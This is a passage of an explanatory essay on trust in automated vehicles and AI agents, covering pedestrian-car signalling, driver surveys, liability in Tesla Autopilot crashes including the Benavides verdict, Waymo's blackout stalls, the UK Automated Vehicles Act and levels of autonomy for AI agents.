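Later research mostly supports the emphasis on movement. Yee Mun Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, review 15 recent articles and thank John D. Lee for helping to inspire the collection. In one of the studies they review, drivers and pedestrians exchanged signals in both directions in 60% of encounters, usually near the beginning. The case for adding external displays to show people what the car will do is less certain. In a virtual reality study, people started to cross earliest when the car had a display that could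 signal that it was yielding. But when the car had this display and did not yield, 3 of 31 participants crossed unsafely, compared with none when there was no display.

Appropriate trust is hard to apply to people in this position. A driver can read the manual and learn the car over months, but a pedestrian has a few seconds and may not realize that the car is automated. In another study from the same collection, only 30% of cyclists noticed that a car seemed to have no driver, and 98% did once prompted. The AAA Foundation's *Expectations and Understanding of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* found that drivers, pedestrians, cyclists and transit riders all tended to trust a human driver more than an automated car. It also warned that false expectations of the technology could put pedestrians at greater risk, so general wariness evidently doesn't protect someone who misjudges a particular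 car.

### What drivers wrote about self-driving cars

Most people have never used a driverless car, so their opinion of them comes from reputation. Lee and Kolodge studied such opinions in a US survey of 7,947 drivers in 2016 and 8,517 in 2017. Respondents rated how much they would trust a vehicle with self-driving technology to operate without a human driver's input, then explained their rating in their own words.

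To avoid reading all 16,464 comments by hand, the researchers used structural topic modeling. A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur together and represents each comment as a mixture of topics. One comment might be 70% about giving up control and 30% about hacking. A structural topic model also estimates how each topic's share varies with other information, here the survey year and the person's rating. A researcher still has to read typical comments to decide what each topic is about.

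The model produced 13 topics. Comments about technology that had been "tested for a long time" were associated with high ratings, and comments about hacking and glitches with low ones. Responses were less favorable in 2017, when people wrote more about accidents involving self-driving cars and about trusting the technology once it was mature. Comments on the second topic could be hopeful or skeptical, and the skeptical ones became more common in 2017. One person trusted that the technology would be safe by the time it was on sale, while another did not trust it "at this point of development".

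News of crashes may have reduced trust, but the comments show only what people mentioned when they explained a rating. Someone who already disliked the idea could have cited the crashes to support that view. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to question the same people before and after a crash.

Lee also drew on Paul Slovic's work on dread risk, the fear of dangers that people can neither observe nor control. He cited an estimate that people perceive such a risk as a thousand times greater than one they control. One respondent could not explain the discomfort and just liked "to be in charge of the car". Lee therefore recognizes control that gives people a sense of their own effectiveness, as well as control that achieves goals or signals intent. Mistakes that a person would easily avoid especially damage trust. Lee's example was a vision system that misclassified images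 after small changes to them.

His remedy was to make automation observable and directable, so that people can see what it is doing and influence it. This is sensible if the influence is real. A button that only calms passengers would lower the perceived risk but not the actual risk, which by the standard of 2004 would encourage overtrust.

### From calibrated trust to responsive machines

Lee opened the talk with his 2004 definition of trust and then listed things it seemed to leave out, including incidental users and networks of people and technology. *Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2021), a review that appeared in print in 2023, addressed these apparent gaps. Erin Chiou had earned her doctorate at Wisconsin, where Lee served on the committee for her dissertation on cooperation between people and automated agents.

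Chiou and Lee start from the premise that machines are becoming more capable and organizations less hierarchical, so a person may work alongside automation instead of supervising it. Researchers who study calibration ask how the machine influences the person's trust. Chiou and Lee also ask how the person can influence the machine, and whether the two cooperate well and recover when something goes wrong. They argue that designers should support a continuing process of trusting, by building automation that responds to people, rather than aim to maximize trust or even to calibrate it.

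They describe this process with four concepts. The situation is what each party stands to gain or lose and how much each depends on the other. Semiotics covers the signals the parties exchange and what those signals mean to them. Sequence is how one interaction affects the next, and strategy is how the parties adapt their choices to each other.

The difference from Lee and See is clearest at a crosswalk. Suppose a pedestrian's trust is perfectly calibrated because she knows exactly what an automated car can detect and how quickly it can stop. If the car yields only if she steps into the road, she is still stuck on the curb, and better information won't help her. Her goal conflicts with the passenger's, and she needs a car that responds when she moves toward the road. Calibration also means less to someone who has no choice about using the automation.

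Calibration is still necessary. If a car sometimes fails to detect people, a pedestrian needs to know that, and a car that usually responds politely could make her less careful. Many researchers still treat calibration as the main aim. McDonald, who co-wrote the 2026 takeover study, said that the promise of automated vehicles depends on it.

The relational account is also harder to test. Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, acknowledge the criticism that it needs a more concrete form. (Jessica Lee is a colleague of Chiou's at Arizona State University.) They define responsivity as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations, and are developing a way to score it. Their five draft criteria are whether the machine:

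- has the resources for its task, and says so in time if it doesn't
- anticipates the person's needs and notices when the person has missed something
- makes clear who is doing what, and takes the initiative when appropriate
- understands its surroundings and keeps track of changes
- puts shared goals ahead of the individual's when they conflict

The last criterion suits the military work the researchers are developing the score for, where a commander sets the shared goal. On a public street, nobody has that authority over the passenger, the pedestrian and the company that runs the car. The researchers plan to test the score with human participants.

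An experiment with a talking robot shows why such tests need to measure more than trust. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had people solve puzzles with the robot. One version offered help and encouragement when it inferred that a person was struggling, and the other mostly waited for questions. People trusted the responsive robot more as long as it could understand them reasonably well, but they were not reliably more accurate with it. Trust that rises without better results may be poorly calibrated. The study was a pilot with a modest sample and incomplete random assignment, and it did not test Chiou and Lee's theory.

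A fair test of Chiou and Lee's account would vary reliability and responsivity separately. In a simulator, pedestrians could repeatedly meet cars that detect people well or badly and that either adjust to a pedestrian's movements or follow a fixed plan. The researchers would record trust, waiting times, near misses, and how well pedestrian and car recover after a misunderstanding. If the account is right, responsive cars will produce better encounters even among pedestrians whose trust is equally well calibrated. The account would be weakened if responsivity added nothing once calibration was taken into account, or if it raised trust in unreliable cars as much as in reliable ones.

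## Responsibility and human roles in driverless cars and AI agents up to 2026

Lee's essay was about design, but other writers soon used it in arguments about blame. In 2020 Canellas and Haga, both members of an AI policy committee at the engineers' association IEEE-USA, cited it to support their legal argument that fatal crashes under partial automation were foreseeable and that the drivers were not solely at fault.

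### Foreseeable crashes

Their main example was Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. They applied a test from the legal scholar Mark Grady, under which a designer can be liable if scientists already knew of a systematic relationship between that kind of accident and a precaution the designer failed to take.

Canellas and Haga answered that researchers had known of such a relationship for nearly 70 years. Fitts reported in 1951 that people cannot keep monitoring something for long. Later studies found that people who only monitor a machine lose track of the situation, tend to trust the machine over contrary evidence, and gradually lose their own skill. Canellas and Haga's argument draws on Lee's essay for the point that automation creates new work for the driver, and on the older research for the claim that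 people do this work badly.

The manufacturers replied that they had warned the drivers. Tesla said that Huang knew Autopilot was imperfect, that the car had warned him several times, and that he could have crashed only if he wasn't watching the road. SAE's standard states that its levels are "not a specification" and impose no requirements. On that reading, a manufacturer can't blame the definition of Level 2 for a poor Level 2 system.

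SAE's point fairly answers the charge that the levels cause bad designs, but it doesn't defend the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, which Canellas and Haga criticized for adopting the levels as its own categories. The manufacturers' reply is weaker, because the research predicts inattention, and a company that warns against it has evidently foreseen it. But a court also has to decide whether the company could reasonably have taken a precaution and whether that precaution would have prevented the crash.

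### "Driving" or "riding"

Warnings also depend on drivers understanding their role. In July 2018, MIT's AgeLab surveyed 292 people, on average in their early sixties, for *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*. Respondents read a name and a definition for each of six types of automation, then ticked the tasks they would still have to do: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, responding in an emergency, or none of these. Of the respondents, 111 read SAE's wording, and the other 181 read names and definitions the researchers had written for consumers.

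The average score was 2.77, which the researchers called a low to moderate understanding. The AgeLab paper gives the maximum as five, but *Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, by Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, gives it as four for the same survey. The result is poor on either scale, because random guessing would earn about half marks.

The new wording didn't solve the problem. It did better than SAE's for two types of automation and worse for two, with no significant difference for the others, even though the researchers compared only the best of their three names for each type. Of those names, "Conditional Self-Driving", where the technology does all the driving under certain conditions, had the lowest score, 1.62. People who got it wrong expected to do work that the definition assigned to the technology, which is safer than the opposite mistake.

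Respondents understood the two ends of the scale best, so the researchers proposed telling people only whether they are "driving" or "riding". They cite Lee to explain why splitting driving into subtasks is too simple, but the two terms are their own. The survey didn't test this pair of terms by itself, so the evidence for it is indirect. *A User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes*, from the education campaign PAVE, has a similar aim and offers categories based on the driver's practical role as a complement to the SAE levels.

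Two words would make it clear who is responsible for safety, which the six levels of driving automation evidently fail to do. But a driver couldn't tell from those words what the car will do in the next few seconds, and a crash in Florida shows why drivers need to know that.

### The Florida verdict

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

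According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot had limited the speed to 45 miles per hour, and McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator. The car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake, but it kept steering. It detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but did not warn him or brake. In the three months he had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts", which lock a driver out of Autopilot for inattention. McGee often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again.

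McGee accepted that watching for stop signs was his job and knew the car wouldn't stop for them, but he also testified that he thought it would stop for a parked car. So he knew he was "driving", in the AgeLab's terms, and still misjudged what the automation would do.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee had already settled with the victims. The jury put Angulo's losses at $70 million, so Tesla's share was $23.1 million. In total, Tesla owed about $243 million, including its share for Benavides's estate and $200 million in punitive damages.

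According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs argued mainly that the design was defective because Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. The owner's manual limited the steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed McGee to use it on Card Sound Road. Mary Cummings, who had replied to Kaber in 2018, testified for the plaintiffs. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies* (2025) reports her evidence that drivers had trouble accessing the manual, that Tesla already had a problem with drivers ignoring warnings, and that it had not adopted geofencing, which blocks a feature on unsuitable roads.

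Tesla (2025), in its motion for a new trial, used the SAE levels as a defense. It argued that SAE's guidance leaves the driver of a Level 2 car to decide whether, when and where to use the system. It said that more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019 and only one, a hands-free Cadillac, had geofencing. Tesla also maintained that no car of that year could have prevented the crash. Its automatic braking was for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and the software that detected the SUV was only collecting data and did not control the brakes.

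Tesla's best argument concerned causation. McGee had his foot on the accelerator and his hand on the wheel, and he drove that road every week. Cummings conceded before the trial that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone without Autopilot. Tesla's argument from SAE's guidance is less convincing. Florida courts consider industry standards, but a standard that imposes no requirements is weak evidence that a design was safe enough.

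The two sides also described the warnings differently. Tesla counted one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. The District Court's order records the message about braking about 66 seconds before impact and no further alert until 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert.

Judge Beth Bloom had refused to dismiss the case before trial. She wrote that McGee's unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026), and the case then went to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and includes a July brief in which the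 Chamber and its allies oppose what they see as a duty to adopt non-standard safety features.

The label "Level 2" correctly indicates that McGee had to watch the road, but it doesn't cover the unsuitable road, the 23 strikeouts, or how his right foot switched off the braking while leaving the steering on. Under Lee's network perspective, a designer would examine each of these links between driver and automation. This is an interpretation of the case, not Lee's own reading. It helps explain why a jury might divide the blame, but the 33% figure can't be derived from Lee's perspective.

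The level also leaves out the two people beside the SUV, who were incidental users in Lee's sense. Marquette University Law School points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing from Tesla. The same car, level and division of fault can therefore lead to a $243 million judgment or to none, depending on whether the victim was a bystander or the driver.

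### Cars with nobody at the wheel

At Level 4 there may be no driver to blame, but people still have work to do. When a power cut in December 2025 put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, many of Waymo's robotaxis stalled and blocked junctions. The cars could treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go, and these requests piled up.

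A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose one remote operator looks after 20 cars, each car asks for help once an hour, and each request takes a minute. Sharing the operator is efficient at that rate, because the cars need only 20 minutes of work an hour. But if a power cut makes every car ask six times an hour, the operator has 120 minutes of work an hour and falls further behind the longer the power cut lasts.

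"Level 4" means that no passenger had to take over, which was true throughout. It doesn't cover how many remote staff there are, how quickly they answer, or how a stopped car affects the traffic behind it. Stopping can count as a fallback under the standard and still leave an ambulance stuck. Lee's diagram includes external operators and other road users, but applying it to the power cut is again an interpretation.

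Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns duties without relying on SAE levels. A car travels "autonomously" under the Act only if its equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. While an authorized feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. That person still has other duties, such as insurance, and must take over after a proper request. A company, called the authorized self-driving entity, is responsible for ensuring that the car continues to drive safely and legally. For journeys with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle.

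This is close to the AgeLab's distinction between "driving" and "riding", but the Act also requires a named organization to be responsible for the second. An SAE level identifies the role of the person in the car but not the company responsible for the machine. Even if the law is perfectly clear about when a user-in-charge's duty begins, someone who has been reading for an hour may still take over badly.

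### Grading AI agents by the user's role

AI agents are software systems that use AI models to do tasks such as searching the web, writing code or making purchases. Researchers have begun to grade them by autonomy, much as engineers grade cars. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, traces this practice from Sheridan and Verplank's work on undersea vehicles through the SAE levels. It calls for stricter controls as an agent's autonomy increases.

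It takes its levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement and names each level after the user's role.

| Level and user's role | What the user does | How the user can control the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help | Has full control of the work |
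| 2: Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3: Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4: Approver | Signs off on consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck | Can approve or refuse |
| 5: Observer | Watches a log of activity | Has only an emergency off switch |

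Feng and colleagues show how one agent could handle a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI at each level of autonomy. At Level 1, the user decides what to read and the agent suggests search terms. At Level 4, the agent chooses its own sources and data, and stops only when it needs something like a password or approval of the report's format. The model and its tools stay the same throughout, so the developer chooses how autonomous the agent is, and capability alone doesn't determine it.

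Other scales grade agents on a different basis. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes grading by the agent's performance, by the agent's role and by the user's role. The labels can be confusing because the AI is a "consultant" at Level 2 of a scale by Morris and colleagues, while the *user* is a consultant at Level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale. A company that advertises a "Level 3 agent" therefore tells customers very little unless it also names the scale.

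### Where the comparison with cars holds

Chiou and Jessica Lee have already linked John D. Lee's work to AI agents by extending the relational view of trust that he developed with Chiou. They argue that function allocation suited the planned work of early factories but is not enough by itself for uncertain situations that need frequent human judgment. They also consider a terms-of-use document an inadequate way to tell people about a machine's limits. McGee, who according to Tesla never opened the owner's manual, illustrates this problem. That example and the rest of the comparison with Feng and colleagues' levels are interpretations.

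Lee's point about new work applies most clearly to the approver. Suppose an agent that pays a company's suppliers asks a manager to approve each of its 200 weekly payments, one of which is wrong. Spending two minutes on each takes the manager nearly seven hours a week and catches one error. A manager who clicks "approve" without reading will be right 99.5% of the time. Feng and colleagues recognize this danger of "rubber stamping" but leave open how to solve it. The company could require approval only for unusual payments, but it would then depend on the agent to recognize them.

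Levels of autonomy can also exaggerate the difference between two agents. Feng and colleagues compare a Level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a Level 4 agent that needs one simple approval to do the same. They argue that the risks are similar because the human contributes so little.

Their framework describes what users are supposed to do but includes no measurements of what they actually do. Human factors researchers found the same gap in the SAE levels. Researchers could fill this gap by inserting known errors into an agent's requests and recording how many errors the approvers catch, how long they spend on each request, and whether their performance declines over the weeks.

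The network perspective also applies to AI agents. An agent that emails a company's customers affects people who never chose to use it, just as a car affects pedestrians. Agents also work with each other, which can create problems that no single agent's level would show. Feng and colleagues expect a group of only Level 1 agents to wait for instructions, and a group of only Level 5 agents to communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

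### Where it fails

Feng and colleagues define an AI agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. An agent might therefore consult its user at every step without involving a human. Under SAE's Level 2, by contrast, a person is supposed to be watching.

People supervising AI agents also often have more time to respond than drivers do. McGee had seconds, but an agent can often wait overnight for an answer, and waiting is usually harmless, unlike stopping in traffic. Designers can therefore have an agent stop and ask, which is mostly not an option in cars. This advantage disappears when the agent acts faster than anybody can read or does something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

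Driving is also a much narrower task than an AI agent's work, and engineers can define an operational design domain for each feature. An agent with a web browser and a company's passwords may face a different kind of task every hour, so a level of autonomy that is sensible for drafting a report may be too risky for moving money. Feng and colleagues partly allow for this by proposing that an outside body issue certificates setting the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the tools or environment changed.

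They also propose a way to test an agent's level, which SAE's standard lacks. The tester first runs the agent without any help. If it fails to reach a chosen success rate, the tester allows approvals, then consultation, and so on until it succeeds. However, the test could give the same level to an agent that fails without help because it is incompetent and one that fails because its developer built it to wait for permission.

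Responsibility may be easier to trace for agents than for cars in one respect, because an agent's work can leave a detailed record. Tesla had a record of McGee's 23 strikeouts and, according to the District Court's order, did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. A company that supplies a payment agent could similarly record how long each approval takes. If its logs showed managers approving payments after one second, the company would have trouble arguing, under the test that Canellas and Haga applied to cars, that nobody could have foreseen a missed error.
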